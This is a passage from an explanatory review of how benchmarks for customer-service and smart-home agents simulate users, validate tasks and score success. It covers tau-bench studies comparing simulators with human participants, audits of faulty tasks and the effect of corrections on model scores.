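Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Each is 0 otherwise. To pass Mei's task, the agent has to return the water bottle, change nothing else in the database and mention both 54.04 and 41.64.

This kind of scoring needs a script that leads to only one correct outcome. If Mei's script didn't say how she wanted her refund, the simulator might choose a different payment method each time. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each script by hand, ran it with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, and revised it until they could find no ambiguity. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked those that the agent rarely or never solved. Four of the 40 failures in one set of GPT-4o conversations still came from typos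 or ambiguity in the scripts.

The simulator can also make mistakes. In one conversation, the simulated customer wanted a less bright lamp and accepted the agent's recommendation without checking the lamp's features. Yao and colleagues suggest that such lapses may be realistic, since real customers vary in skill and a good agent should cope with them. But that defence only works if the simulator makes roughly the same mistakes as people, about as often. Yao and colleagues did not compare it with human customers.

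### A customer with a phone

In technical support, the customer has to do some of the work. A phone company's agent can enable roaming on a customer's line, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain that works this way. The simulated user has 30 functions for operating a mock phone, 15 of which change the phone's state. The environment now includes two databases, the company's and the phone's, and the agent and user can each change the situation the other faces. At the end, a program checks whether the phone works.

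Barres and colleagues also tested agents without a user, giving them a description of the problem and control of the phone. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide a user, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Some of this drop may come from the simulator's mistakes rather than the agents' trouble explaining what to do.

The simulated user's persona also affects how well agents perform. Agents tended to do better with a patient 41-year-old office administrator than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing. When the script gave no persona, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, so a simulator without a persona does not represent an average customer.

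Two annotators read every conversation in a sample where GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. They found simulator errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. Most were harmless, but errors stopped the agent from completing the task in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. With this simulator, even a perfect agent would score only about 87% on the airline tasks. Barres and colleagues credit the lower telecom error rates to the mock phone, which limits what the simulated user can do and lets it look up the phone's status instead of making it up.

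### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

Xuhui Zhou, Weiwei Sun and colleagues released the largest comparison of these simulators with people, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, in March 2026 and later revised it. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task, and ran 31 language models as simulators on the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so any difference in its success came from the customer or from chance.

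They summarise how closely a simulator resembles people in a *User-Sim Index* (USI), which averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four of these concern behaviour: communication style (D1), how much information the user gives and when (D2), clarification (D3), and reactions to errors (D4). Each combines several measures, such as the share of turns that contain a polite word. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

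Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

The fifth score concerns outcomes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty and compare the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |simulated success rate in b − human success rate in b|

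Here n_b is the number of tasks in band b and N is the total. ECE stands for expected calibration error, and zero is a perfect match. The sixth score, Eval, measures how closely a model's answers to a questionnaire about the conversation match people's answers. The index is then

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

Comparing the three groups of participants with one another gave an index of 92.7, a realistic ceiling for the simulators. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. The table shows selected results, with the outcome score converted to the 0–100 scale.

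| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Outcomes | Ratings | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
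| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Index scores tended to rise with general ability only among OpenAI's models.

The index is a poor guide for someone who only wants the right success rate, because outcomes make up a sixth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human success rates as closely as one group of people matched another, but it has one of the lowest indexes because it sounded very unlike a person. It could still be inaccurate on individual tasks, since those errors may cancel out within a band.

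### An easier customer

People and models differ most visibly in how they give information. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human participant replied "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, people wrote far more very short messages (three words or fewer) than GPT-4o did.

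Simulators also used less accusatory language than human participants. When the agent brought up the wrong reservation, one participant just wrote "Wrong reservation", twice, while GPT-4o, in the same task, apologised and asked the agent for help finding the right one. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues counted certain words and phrases in every turn, not only after mistakes, so the counts don't directly measure how users react to errors.

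The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Most general-purpose simulators gave it a higher success rate, up to 77.8%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe this as an "easy mode" for agents. The four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or talk like people gave rates below 63.6%, probably because they had trouble following the scripts rather than because they behaved like real users. UserLM-8B sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

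The human figure may be somewhat high. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen the participants' conversations and kept only those it classified as showing that the person had played the role and answered the questionnaire responsibly. This is a sensible way to remove careless work, but it may also have removed some confused people, who are among the hardest customers to help.

### What the customers thought

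After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed the task. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench counts as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it counts as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. So they were about as likely to judge a conversation successful when it failed the benchmark as when it passed.

Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of success. If the policy forbids a refund, the agent passes by refusing it, but the customer doesn't get the refund. The questionnaire had a separate answer for this situation, and 81% of the conversations given that answer had officially passed.

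The participants could also be wrong, because they had no access to the database. A customer might leave happy without knowing that the agent had exchanged the wrong item. Some of τ-bench's stored answers are wrong too. The result is good evidence that the official score doesn't measure customer satisfaction, but weaker evidence that it is an inaccurate measure of what the agent did.

Using a language model to fill in the questionnaire doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the rating scale on average, and its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale. It gave slightly lower ratings than people did for whether the agent had finished the task.

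### Customers in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), published earlier, in January, used fewer tasks with many more people per task. The researchers ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, giving 18 in total. They removed names and personality descriptions from the scripts, and each participant played four customers.

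| | Zhou, Sun and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 165, airline and retail | 18, retail |
| Participants | 451, United States | About 340, United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Conversations with people per task | 3 | About 75 |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Success with simulators | Up to 77.8% | 50.0%, fixed by the choice of tasks |

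Seshadri and colleagues first tested whether the choice of simulator changes an agent's success rate, using all 115 retail tasks. The GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Its success rates with GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking as the customer fell in between. Two companies using different simulators could therefore publish noticeably different scores for the same agent on the same tasks.

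They then compared simulated and human customers on the 18 tasks. On tasks the agent had solved in 60% of its simulated attempts, it succeeded with only 39.0% of US participants, so the simulator made these moderately hard tasks look too easy. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had never solved in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants.

The result for the hardest tasks may be partly an artefact, because Seshadri and colleagues used the same five attempts to choose the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rate. An agent with a true success rate of 31% would fail five times in a row about 16% of the time, so some of these tasks may be in the hardest group because of bad luck. Fresh attempts would probably have produced a few successes. Bad luck is less likely to explain the result for the moderately hard tasks. The agent's average over all retail tasks was about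 68%, so fresh attempts at the 60% tasks should, if anything, have given a slightly higher rate and widened the gap with people. But each group has only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

The agent succeeded with 50.6% of White US participants who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% versus 33.4%, although the older AAVE group had only 22 people. Because dialect and race coincide completely, the study can't separate their effects.

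The calibration error was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 for Standard American English speakers, 18.9 for both AAVE speakers and Indian participants, and in between for Kenyans and Nigerians. Since every group is compared with the same simulated success rates, much of the extra error for AAVE speakers comes from the agent serving them worse. A developer who tested only with the simulator would not see this difference between groups.

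Both studies found that the customer can change an agent's score and that GPT-4o is two to three times as polite as people. Their findings on length seem to conflict. Seshadri and colleagues found that people and the simulator took a similar number of turns and used a similar number of words per turn, whereas Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that people wrote far more very short messages. Both can be true if people alternate between short replies and longer explanations while the simulator's messages stay near the average length.

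Responsibility for failures also differs between simulated and human customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged the agent solely responsible for 48.9% of failures with simulated customers but 24.5% of those with people. They judged the human customer solely responsible for 62.2%, for example for misunderstanding something or only partly following the script. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's tool calls and might overlook the need to check what the customer meant.

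### Obeying the script and resembling a person

A simulator can fail in two separate ways: it can disobey its script, or it can follow the script in a way that no person would. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, measure only obedience. In September 2026, they tested seven simulators on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 turned each script and the general instructions to simulators into a list of criteria, such as not revealing a phone number before the agent asks for it. It later judged whether each conversation met them. If c₁ to c_m are 1 for each criterion met and 0 for each one broken, a conversation scores

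f = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m

so one broken criterion makes the whole conversation a failure. The *User Fidelity Score* is the average of f. This is a strict standard, because a typical task has five or six criteria. A simulator that met each one 97% of the time, independently, would score only about 84%.

The best simulator, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 86.4%, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.9%. Price was a poor predictor of how well a simulator followed its instructions. Gemma-31B, which anyone can download, scored 84.5% at less than two cents per conversation, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.8% at about 18 cents.

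GPT-5.5's average success rate varied from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator, a range of 15.2 points. On the retail tasks alone, the range was almost 30 points. Of the successful conversations, 24.4% contained at least one breach of the script.

The most common breach was giving information too early. One telecom customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number, before the agent had asked for either. Jain and Sandhu compared conversations with the same simulator and domain, and found that the agent's success rate was on average only 4.3 points lower when the user gave information early, though in some comparisons it was higher. Abandoning or changing the customer's goal was much rarer but lowered the success rate by 51.5 points.

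This makes it less likely that early disclosure explains the "easy mode". A capable agent would have asked for the phone number anyway, so receiving it early mostly saves work. In successful conversations, early disclosure saved the agent an average of 1.06 tool calls and 0.26 questions. But the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Weaker agents might also benefit more, since they are more likely to forget to ask.

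Jain and Sandhu's results also complicate the case for giving the simulated user a phone. Their seven simulators followed the script in an average of 55% of telecom conversations, compared with 78% to 82% in the other domains, whereas Barres and colleagues had found the fewest simulator errors in telecom. This may be partly because Jain and Sandhu count every early disclosure as a failure. But simulators also don't always use the phone. One said it was turning off airplane mode but didn't call the function to do it.

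The judging also has errors. According to the logs, the simulated user never made a required change to the phone in 54 telecom conversations, yet Claude judged that 23 of these met every criterion. The scores are therefore probably somewhat too high, although checking the logs for these changes would not have altered the ranking.

Following its script perfectly would not make a simulator realistic. Real callers often give their name before anyone asks, which would break the script. They also misread instructions, which a perfectly obedient simulator would never do. The simulator's obedience is the right thing to measure when testing whether an agent can follow a policy under controlled conditions. Predicting how the agent will do with the public also requires a simulator that makes some of the mistakes real people make.

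### Attempts to make simulators more human

The simplest fix is to tell the simulator how people behave. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks, asking it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The model's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | Human-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
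| Turns with polite words | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Turns containing a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Turns showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The prompt worked for politeness and for the timing of information, but the simulator expressed too much uncertainty and showed less emotion, even though the prompt asked for frustration. Most of the drop in the index came from the score for reactions to errors, which fell from 73.6 to 50.1. That score is very sensitive because the behaviours it counts are rare. A fall in emotional turns from 1.3% to 0.7% reduces the Dice score for that measure from 100 to 70. The larger calibration error is more worrying, because the agent's success rates with the simulator moved further from its success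 rates with people.

Seshadri and colleagues made a narrower change, telling GPT-4o to use polite words at most once or twice per conversation. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for Standard American English speakers. They also tried giving the simulator a name and city from each country, which reduced the error by 7.9 points for India, increased it by 8.6 for Kenya and made little difference for Nigeria. These changes may be partly noise. After the politeness change, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty group, which suggests five attempts are too few to classify a task reliably.

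*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) describes a more elaborate method that learns from recorded conversations. A trained model compresses a conversation into a list of numbers that captures how the user behaves, then turns those numbers into written directions for any simulator. The training data contrasted what people said with what ordinary simulators would have said. Kantharuban and Mueller tested the method on 483 of the human conversations that Zhou, Sun and colleagues had collected. It reproduced the agent's success rates and types of failure better than other methods that give the simulator a persona. But when the simulator was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, using no persona came closest to the agent's success rate with human users.

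They also found that the most human-sounding simulators were often not the best at reproducing the agent's successes and failures. This fits the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and means builders have to check outcomes separately.

### Can the measures detect a bad simulator?

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether existing measures give faulty simulated users lower scores. They introduced ten faults, such as changing the user's goal, stopping early, revealing every requirement at the start or approving broken work. Three sets of measures each caught five or six of the ten.

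The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index did little better than chance at telling normal conversations from faulty ones. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues calculated how often it would rank a normal set of conversations above a faulty set. Even when every conversation in the faulty set had the fault, it would do so 55% to 61% of the time for the five faults they tested this way, compared with 50% by chance. One of these faults was revealing requirements too early, which the index is supposed to measure. The tasks involved building things such as web apps and games, so the index's word lists for customer service may not have suited them.

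Their own measures detected all ten faults, but not equally well. The measures of overall behaviour missed the simulated users who stopped early. The normal simulator talked for longer than real people do, so cutting its conversations short made them look more human.

A simulated user that sounds natural can also be a poor judge of the work. One simulated user in the study asked for a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced the images, while another only wrote prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

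### People playing customers

The human participants in the two τ-bench studies were also playing roles, reading a script about someone else's order and trying to get what that person wanted. A real customer knows which lamp they bought and why they don't like it, so some of the misunderstandings that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on users may come from reading an unfamiliar script. But participants had no money at stake, so real customers would probably be more persistent and more annoyed. The gap between 63.6% and 77.8% therefore reflects the difference between models and people playing the same part. The success rate with real customers could be higher or lower than either figure.

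Zhou, Hsu and colleagues avoided this problem by using 351 sessions in which 348 people, writing in 23 languages, had brought their own work to an agent. They had six simulators replay these sessions, ranked nine agents by how satisfied the simulated users seemed, and compared the rankings with one based on real users' reactions. A simulator from an earlier benchmark, SimulatorArena, agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.67. If there were no ties, it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did. The simulator that behaved most like real users overall, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, had a correlation of 0.44, or 26 of the 36 pairs.

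## Checking that tasks are solvable and labels are correct

Generated tasks can contain errors that make a good agent fail or let a bad one pass. For example, the goal might be impossible to reach, or the instruction might not match it. Builders look for these errors in stages, usually starting with automatic checks and ending with human reviewers.

### Automatic checks

A *schema check* compares each stored tool call with the device's list of functions and permitted arguments. If a lamp accepts brightness values from 0 to 100, the check rejects a reference solution that sets it to 200. It would have caught some of the faults that Masood and colleagues found in HomeBench, including calls to undefined functions. But it would accept a brightness of 80 when the user wanted 20, since both are valid. It also misses commands in the wrong order, such as setting an air conditioner's fan speed before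 turning it on.

Replaying the reference solution catches mistakes in the order. The builder restores the starting state s₀, runs the stored calls a₁ to aₙ, and checks the result against the goal g:

s₁ = T(s₀, a₁), …, sₙ = T(sₙ₋₁, aₙ), and sₙ must satisfy g

A successful replay shows that the goal is reachable. It doesn't show that the instruction describes that goal, because the replay doesn't use the instruction. If a builder replaced the request about the lamp with one about the oven, the replay would still succeed.

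Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, had such a mismatch. One task's instructions specified a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, but its tests checked for the output of a different one, Spark SQL. SynthDCB's request to make a lamp "warmer by 300" seems to have warm and cool reversed, and it would also pass a replay.

Replay is even weaker evidence if the builder created the goal from the reference solution. *SMH-Bench* runs a model's answer in the simulator and records the resulting changes as the goal, according to its appendix. Replaying that answer from the same state has to produce the same changes, even if the model misunderstood the request.

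Infeasible requests have no solution to replay, so the builder has to show instead that no sequence of calls would work. This is easy when the request needs a device that doesn't exist, but harder when it asks to cool a room that is already as cool as its devices can make it. Replaying an empty solution is also a useful check that an agent can't pass by doing nothing.

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark with emotional users, gives some idea of how many errors replaying reference solutions can miss. Its builders ran this check and used a language model to settle unclear cases. People then reviewed all 580 tasks and found that 101 (17%) needed correction. The builders also looked for missing information and conflicts with company policy, which may account for some of the 101.

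When a task asks a question, the builder can check the stored answer by recomputing it from the simulated state. For "Which lights are on in the kitchen?", a program lists the kitchen lights that are on and compares the list with the stored answer. SMH-Bench does this, and also checks the triggers of scheduled tasks and whether ambiguous requests need clarification in the simulated home. "Turn off the bedroom light", for example, is ambiguous only if the bedroom has more than one light. Recomputing catches wrong or outdated answers, but the program must interpret the question as a user would. If someone asks which rooms are "too warm", the program needs a threshold that the user never gave.

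### Review by models and people

A language model can compare the instruction with the goal, which replay can't do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this kind of review on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the company policy, the stored answer and the record of a failed attempt, and asked whether the agent or the task was at fault. The researchers themselves found faults in 25 tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of those 25, and Sonnet flagged 33, including 24 of the 25.

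The models therefore missed very few faulty tasks but seem to have raised many false alarms, though some of these may have been justified. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, had already audited the same tasks at Amazon and flagged 24, all of which Sonnet also flagged. Kirgis and colleagues considered four of these 24 sound. If a task counts as faulty when either team flagged it, Sonnet found 28 of 29 faulty tasks and raised only five false alarms. However, Kirgis and colleagues started their manual review from automatic flags, which may have made the models look more thorough than they were.

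Reviewing only failed attempts also misses tasks in which a wrong stored answer lets a mistaken agent pass. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) suggests this problem is substantial, at least for benchmarks that ask models to write database queries. After correcting the stored answers in part of one such benchmark, the researchers retested 16 agents. On average, 16.4 of each agent's results changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. Twelve agents' scores rose by up to 31% in relative terms, and four fell by up to 7%. The ranking also changed, unlike in the ImageNet example.

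People can judge whether a request makes sense as well as whether it matches the goal. For SimuHome, Seo and colleagues had two graduate students independently read all 600 requests and correct any that didn't match their goals. They report the students' agreement as a Cohen's κ (kappa) of 0.92, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. κ is 1 when they agree on every item and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Suppose each student marked 10% of the requests as mismatched. By chance, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, of the requests. A κ of 0.92 would then mean they agreed on 98.6%, leaving about nine disagreements in 600.

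This is very high agreement, but two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. The published request for a light at "80 percent" has a recorded setting of level 80 on a scale of 254, and apparently neither student caught the mismatch. Both research tool agents, so they may also find technical requests clearer than most people would. Reviewers who know the goal can more easily read it into a vague request, so a stricter test would hide the goal and have them write down what they think the user wants.

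The two audits of τ-bench agreed less, giving the same verdict on 41 of the 50 airline tasks (κ = 0.64). Some of this difference is unsurprising, because deciding whether a refund follows company policy is harder than checking whether a request names the right fan speed.

In SMH-Bench, people review the tasks after the simulator checks, so they can concentrate on errors a program would miss. They consider whether the instruction sounds natural, whether the task belongs in its category, and whether it conflicts with the dialogue or the user's stored preferences. These criteria don't explicitly include whether the instruction asks for the recorded goal, though a careful reviewer might notice a mismatch.

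### What a 10% sample can show

People can read all 600 tasks in SimuHome or all 1,100 in SMH-Bench, but HomeBench has 173,647 instructions, so Li and colleagues checked 10% of those in each home. They credit two of their three criteria, semantic alignment and action consistency, to Iskander and colleagues' 2024 work on the quality of synthetic tool-use data.

An average home has about 1,740 instructions, so they would have checked about 174. Suppose they found no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is

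(1 − p)^174

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.7%. The shortcut of dividing three by the sample size gives the same result (3/174). So even a sample with no errors couldn't rule out an error rate of about 1.7%, or some 30 wrong instructions in that home. If the samples from all 100 homes had no errors, the upper limit on the whole dataset's error rate would be about 0.02%.

But a home may not have needed a perfect sample to pass. The pass mark was a score above 4, with zero for any mismatch, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they combined the scores. If they averaged them on a five-point scale, a home could pass with mismatches in 34 of its 174 sampled instructions, or almost 20%, as long as the others all scored five. If every instruction had to score above 4, the sample could not contain any mismatches.

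Masood and colleagues' later work suggests that the samples were not all free of errors. They discarded 8.5% of the instructions in their test set. If the same share of a home's instructions were wrong, a sample of 174 would contain no errors only about once in five million draws. Either Masood and colleagues' rewording caused most of the inconsistencies, or Li and colleagues' checks missed many errors.

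A 10% sample also provides little information about rare types of request within a home. HomeBench has about ten requests per home that involve several devices and are entirely infeasible, so a typical sample would include only one. A better design would sample the rare types at a higher rate and weight the results when estimating the overall error rate.

Checking the tasks most likely to be faulty finds errors more efficiently than random sampling, but it can't measure how common errors are. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark for answering questions about documents, draws its corrections from questions that one system answered confidently but got wrong. The paper acknowledges that the overall error rate is still unknown and that measuring it would take a random audit. For example, if 100 randomly chosen tasks included five faulty ones, the true rate would probably be between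 about 2% and 11%.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The most systematic guide to these checks is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues (the authors of *Establishing Best Practices*, rather than SynthDCB) published in July 2025. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of problems and their own experience as builders. The checklist has three parts:

- **Task validity** covers the tools, the environment and the task itself. Builders should clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, verify the stored answers and, ideally, provide a program that solves each task.
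- **Outcome validity** covers the scoring, with separate items for different methods, such as comparing text or checking the final state.
- **Benchmark reporting** covers what builders publish, including their data and code, the likely effect of known flaws, and the statistical uncertainty of the scores.

One checklist item on task validity is to investigate surprising results. If agents consistently fail easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut. GPT-4o's 0.0% on HomeBench's all-infeasible multi-device requests should prompt such an investigation. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they noticed that agents always passed one type of attack. The agents could directly reach a server that they were supposed to reach only through the website under attack. Closing this route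 lowered the agents' success rates by 10%.

Zhu and colleagues then audited ten popular benchmarks, giving each one point for every item it satisfied. They found that seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

The audit counts a flaw whether it affects a few tasks or all of them, so these numbers don't mean that 70% of benchmarks are useless. Zhu and colleagues chose the ten benchmarks for their popularity and range, and most of them test skills such as programming, so the audit doesn't show how common flaws are in device benchmarks. Some of the problems affect simulated devices less than live services. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer software, changes to real websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one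 agent's score on them by 28 percentage points. A simulated home can't change in this way unless its builders release a new version.

### How corrections changed τ-bench scores

τ-bench shows how much such flaws can matter. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed all its airline and retail tasks and found stored answers that broke the company's own rules. In one, the correct solution was supposedly to exchange an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different version. They also judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when there are two on file, and the scorer accepts only one.

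Cuadron and colleagues estimated that errors in the data limited even a perfect agent to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They corrected the answers, added detail to the instructions and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. The table shows average success rates over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
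|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 went from last place to first. With only 50 tasks, the original scores were too close to rank the models, but GPT-5 gained 33.6 points while Qwen gained only 9.2. This may be because a model that follows the policy carefully loses more points when the stored answers violate it. Kirgis and colleagues used a similar idea to find faulty tasks, looking for those on which more capable models did relatively worse.

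Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks instead of correcting them. They measured pass^5, the chance that an agent solves a task in all of five attempts, for 13 models. Dropping the 25 airline tasks they considered faulty raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on the dropped tasks was only 1.6%. Because they used low success rates as one sign of a fault, the remaining tasks may also be somewhat easier than a fully corrected set would be. Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard, has a *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks that lists known problems in 24 of the 50. It uses the other 26 for its main results.

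Many of the errors carried over into τ²-Bench, which reused the airline and retail tasks. Sierra, the company behind Yao and colleagues' original benchmark, corrected tasks in all three domains for τ³-Bench in March 2026, using Amazon's audit and suggestions from outside contributors, including Anthropic. According to EvalScope's *tau3 bench* documentation, there were more than 75 fixes across the airline, retail and new banking tasks. Fault reports from AI companies are useful, but these companies have more reason to look for errors that make their own models fail than for errors that let them pass.

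These fixes also make scores from different releases hard to compare. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) notes that the March release changed some stored answers and user scripts without changing the task numbers. The release also added a language-model judge to the scoring of most retail tasks. Two papers could therefore report results for the same task number but have tested different versions of the task.

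Some faults remained after these revisions. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid. On the six repaired airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 27.8% in the original English version to 77.8% in the repaired Japanese version. Its success rate on 41 unmodified tasks fell from 95.1% to 85.4%, so the change of language probably doesn't explain the improvement. The size of the gain is uncertain because the model made only three attempts at each of the six tasks. Weaker models often did worse on the repaired tasks, probably because they found Japanese harder.

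Translation can also introduce new faults. Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the cause of each failure in their version and in one made mostly by machine translation. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, it attributed 54 of 86 failed retail attempts to the benchmark in the machine-translated version, but only 4 of 63 in theirs. The main cause was that the machine-translated tool descriptions were in Japanese while the functions still expected English arguments. Replaying the reference solutions might not have revealed this, because stored calls with English arguments would still work.

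## How success is scored

Benchmark builders score success in four main ways. They match the agent's tool calls with stored ones, compare the final state with the goal, check that certain steps took place, or ask a language model to judge. Many benchmarks combine several of these methods.

### One request, four scorers

Suppose a user says, "Put the bedroom lamp on at 20%." The lamp is off, its last brightness was 70%, and it rejects brightness commands until it is on. The reference solution turns on the lamp and then sets it to 20%.

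Simple versions of the four scorers would work as follows. The first ignores lookups and requires the agent's commands to match the two in the reference solution, in any order. The second requires the lamp to be on at 20% when the agent stops. The third requires the agent to have listed the bedroom's devices and to have sent the command for 20%. The fourth gives the request and the full record of the attempt to a language model.

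| What the agent does | Good result? | Tool calls | Final state | Required steps | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets 30% by mistake, notices and corrects it to 20% | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Probably pass |
| Activates a "reading" scene that puts the lamp on at 20% | Yes | Fail | Pass | Fail | Probably pass |
| Guesses the lamp's name correctly without looking it up | Debatable | Pass | Pass | Fail | Uncertain |
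| Sends the two commands in the wrong order, so the lamp comes on at 70% | No | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass if it overlooks the error message |
| Does what the user asked but also turns off the heating | No | Fail | Pass | Pass | Probably fail |

The final state is the best guide to success in these examples. Its one clear flaw is that it leaves out the heating, which a builder can fix by checking more of the home. τ-bench checks the most, since it requires the whole database to match the expected one. SimuHome compares only the relevant devices and room conditions. In SynthDCB, Zhu and colleagues record unexpected changes as a separate diagnostic, so these changes count against the agent only if the hidden target requires something to stay the same.

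Checking the final state also reveals little about timing. In one SynthDCB task, the user wanted a phone's power saving turned on one to five minutes after a timer finished. GPT-6 Luna turned it on in the same simulated minute. The final state met all six conditions, and only a separate timing check caught the mistake.

A benchmark can also fail an agent that did what the user asked. GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted a car's air suspension as requested and then waited a minute, by which time the adjustment had finished. The attempt was scored as a failure because the target state had the suspension still moving, with one minute to go. Zhu and colleagues class this as the agent's timing error. But a driver would presumably want the adjustment to finish, so it looks more like a failure of outcome validity.

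### Success rate and F1

Whichever method a builder chooses, the headline number is usually the success rate:

success rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

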